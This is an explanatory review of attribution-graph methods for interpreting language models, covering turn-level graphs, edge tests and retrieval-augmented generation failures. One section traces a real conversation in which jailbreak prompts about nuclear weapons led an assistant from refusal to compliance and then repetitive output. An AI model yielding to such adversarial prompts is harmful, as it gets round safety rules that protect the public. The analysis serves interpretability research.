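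Turn-level graphs also need fewer backward passes. A program can inject the target's direction at every position in its turn at once, so one pass gives all the edges into that turn-level feature. The 250-token conversation would take about 5,000 passes instead of 128,000. Each pass still covers every token, so it takes longer as messages get longer. With a fixed number of turns, the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, until pairwise attention accounts for most of it. If the conversation grows by adding turns of the same length, the work still grows with the square of its length, but it remains much smaller than for a token-level graph.

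### Finding the relevant instruction in a long prompt

To test whether the graphs point to the right part of a prompt, the researchers had Claude write a 12-paragraph system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation). Each paragraph gave a different instruction, such as never to discuss politics or to show every step in mathematics. The researchers treated each paragraph as a turn. Claude also wrote eight questions, each meant to make one paragraph relevant.

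For each question, the researchers calculated the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution to the output. They compared it with the same paragraph's share when the user made a neutral request. The table gives the results for turn-averaged features. The last column is the sum of the first two figures.

| Relevant instruction | Share with neutral request (%) | Increase (percentage points) | Share with relevant question (%) |
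|---|---|---|---|
| Name and creator | 20.2 | 1.8 | 22.0 |
| Give a crisis line number | 6.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Show steps in mathematics | 6.2 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Avoid politics | 8.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| State the knowledge cutoff | 5.1 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Decline cooking questions | 9.1 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Offer a haiku | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Marine biology expertise | 13.8 | 0.3 | 14.1 |

The relevant paragraph's share rose for every question with all three types of autoencoder, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of eight increases out of eight would be 1 in 256.

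The increases are small, however, and a reader could not find the relevant paragraph by looking for the largest share. For four of the eight questions, the relevant paragraph's share stayed below 8.3%, which is an equal share among 12 paragraphs, so some other paragraph must have had a larger share. The graph was informative only when compared with a second graph for a neutral request. The test also does not show an advantage for turn-averaged features, since per-token features gave almost the same increases.

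### Tracing a conversation that broke down

The 14-turn graph covers a real conversation in which the assistant first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. Pruning the graph with the usual thresholds left about 1,300 nodes (18%) and 110,000 edges (1%). Both percentages are higher than in a short transcoder graph, where 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges typically remain.

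They then traced the strongest edges back from the repetitive output by hand. A feature for repetitive text at layer 21 received a strong edge from a layer-16 feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety rules). Tracing back from that feature led to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. This suggests that the adversarial prompts contributed to the breakdown.

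When the researchers tried to build the same explanation from per-token features, they found no feature specific to adversarial prompts. The edges into the repetition feature came from features that made little sense as causes, such as those for chemical names and JSON.

This is the best argument for turn-averaged features, but it comes from a single conversation. The explanation also depends on labels written by a language model, and a plausible chain of labels may not describe the true cause. A more direct test would be to suppress the jailbreak feature and see whether the repetition stops.

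### Testing the edges

The researchers did test individual edges on a larger scale. They used 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns, and built three graphs per conversation, one for each type of autoencoder. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. In each intervention, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation.

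The direction of the measured effect matched the sign of the edge at least 95% of the time in every graph. The sizes agreed less well. Per-token features had the highest rank correlation between edge weights and measured effects, and nested features had the highest linear correlation. Turn-averaged features did worse, which the researchers expected because averaging removes details that vary from token to token.

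Agreement fell as conversations got longer. The researchers think this is because longer sequences accumulate more effects that a first-order approximation leaves out. The test's design could also explain part of the decline. For turn-averaged features, the edge weight includes the source's activation and gives an average effect per token, while the intervention adds the same vector at every token regardless of activation or turn length. Even in a completely linear model, edge weights from turns of different lengths would therefore not agree perfectly with the intervention's effects, and longer conversations may contain more variation in turn length.

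The test also stopped at pre-activations, and very small changes can determine whether a feature is active afterwards. Li (2026) found this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, which studied per-token autoencoders with a top-k rule on models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change.

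An ordinary first-order graph keeps the set of active features fixed, so it misses these switches. For one pair of layers, Li measured a median error of 0.739, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change at all. Correcting this by using the predicted changes to reselect the active features reduced the error to 0.121. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, the corrected features predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the uncorrected ones.

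These results may not carry over exactly to turn averages, which might change less when one feature changes. On the other hand, Li's edges crossed only one layer, while edges in the turn-level graphs cross five to 15, so nonlinear effects have more opportunity to build up.

### How much the features explain

The researchers calculated completeness and the replacement score on the same numbers of conversations at each length. Both measure how much of a graph's influence comes through features rather than error nodes. At every conversation length, nested features scored highest on both measures, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged features.

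Nested features reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse than per-token features did, so their result suggests that training some features on whole turns helps even when others still describe individual tokens. But nested features did badly when the judge compared descriptions of a turn, so the features that account for most of the computation may not be the easiest to read.

Both scores rose with conversation length, while agreement with interventions fell. A longer conversation's graph can therefore look more complete even though its edges predict the model's behaviour less well. The researchers suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that embeddings may account for less of the influence, but they did not test either explanation.

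A turn-level node also cannot show which word mattered. If a user's message mentions Dallas once among 200 tokens, a turn-averaged feature might show that the message is about American geography, but not which city it named. Chains of reasoning between words in the same message are hard to recover for the same reason. The graph also includes only four of the model's 28 layers, so any steps between those layers are missing.

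The method therefore suits questions about which message or instruction influenced a reply, and what kind of content that message or instruction contained. It would be a poor choice for explaining how the model retrieved a particular fact. A researcher could use a turn-level graph to find the important message, then trace the individual tokens within it while holding the rest of the conversation fixed.

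### Summing features for retrieved documents

A graph can also keep every token separate and merge the features at each one. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The researchers wanted to know why the model may still answer wrongly when the passages contain the answer.

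One method uses transcoders to calculate attribution between features, then adds up the effects between each pair of tokens. Each node represents a token position at one layer, and each edge shows how much one token's features affected another's. This makes the graph easier to analyse but does not reduce the computation needed to build it, because the program has to calculate the feature effects before adding them up.

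The number of edges still grows with the square of the prompt length. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 32-layer model such as Llama-3 8B, which Guo and colleagues used, the graph could have 32,000 nodes and 248 million edges. Merging the layers as well would leave 1,000 nodes and about 500,000 edges. They describe their retrieved text only as having a fixed size and do not report prompt lengths, node counts or running times, so their study does not show how long an input the method can handle.

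In principle, a program could calculate the summed edges with fewer backward passes. Injecting all the encoder vectors for one layer and position together gives the sum of their rows, so each layer and position would need only one pass. With 64 active features at each, that would be a sixty-fourth as many passes. This would work only for signed sums, in which positive and negative effects can cancel.

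*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, built an attribution graph for the last token of a model's answer, then repeated the process for each generated token that had contributed. It merged the graphs so that readers didn't have to study each one separately, but the program still had to build them all. A single example took between half an hour and three hours on an H200 GPU, depending on the length of the model's reasoning.

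Guo and colleagues analysed 3,000 graphs for their main comparison. If each graph had taken as long as an example in the earlier paper, the total would have been 1,500 to 9,000 GPU hours. They may have used a faster procedure, so this figure is only an illustration.

Merged nodes are also harder to test precisely. To check whether a node mattered, Dai and colleagues set everything at that token and layer to zero. In one example, doing this to the word "the" at layer 20 made a model switch from English to Chinese partway through its answer. This shows the position mattered, but not which of its features did.

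### Differences between right and wrong answers

The main comparison used three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, Guo and colleagues built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and influence was less concentrated in a single node. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 18.

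The researchers interpret this as deeper processing of the evidence. The result could also arise if correct and incorrect answers differed in length, because the longest path and the density of connections both depend on the number of tokens. Comparing answers of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

They also trained a classifier to predict from a graph whether the answer was correct. On average, it was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer. This shows the graphs contain useful information about errors. But the classifier learned from 500 labelled examples for each set of questions, while the model had no such training. A classifier trained on simpler information, such as answer length, would be a fairer comparison.

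A further test used 667 questions whose retrieved passages included both helpful and distracting text. The researchers grouped tokens into the question, the parts of the answer that matched the passages, and the parts that did not. In correct answers, more of the attribution ran between tokens of the question, especially in the first eight layers. In incorrect answers, more ran from the question to the parts of the answer that matched the passages. This grouping simplifies the comparison but leaves out the passages themselves, so it cannot show which passage misled the model.

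The researchers then altered the model's attention to encourage the pattern they had seen in correct answers. In the early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers.

This practical benefit did not require anyone to read individual features. It is weaker evidence that the graphs explain the errors, because the researchers found the pattern and tested the change on the same 667 questions. The change also acted on attention patterns, which the graphs hold fixed, so it did not test the edges directly.

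### Grouping nodes in a finished graph

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) propose grouping related features into larger nodes, searching the simplified graph first, and then examining the promising groups in detail. They say this makes searches practical for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Their results do not establish this. In one table, removing the hierarchy makes the program more than three times as fast, although the hierarchy is supposed to save time. The running time for the largest model is given as 28,400 seconds, or about eight hours, in one place and 28.4 hours in another. The experiments also use short tasks and never vary the prompt length. Even if the search were as fast as Uddin and colleagues claim, it starts from an existing graph, so a long prompt's edges would still have to be computed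 first.
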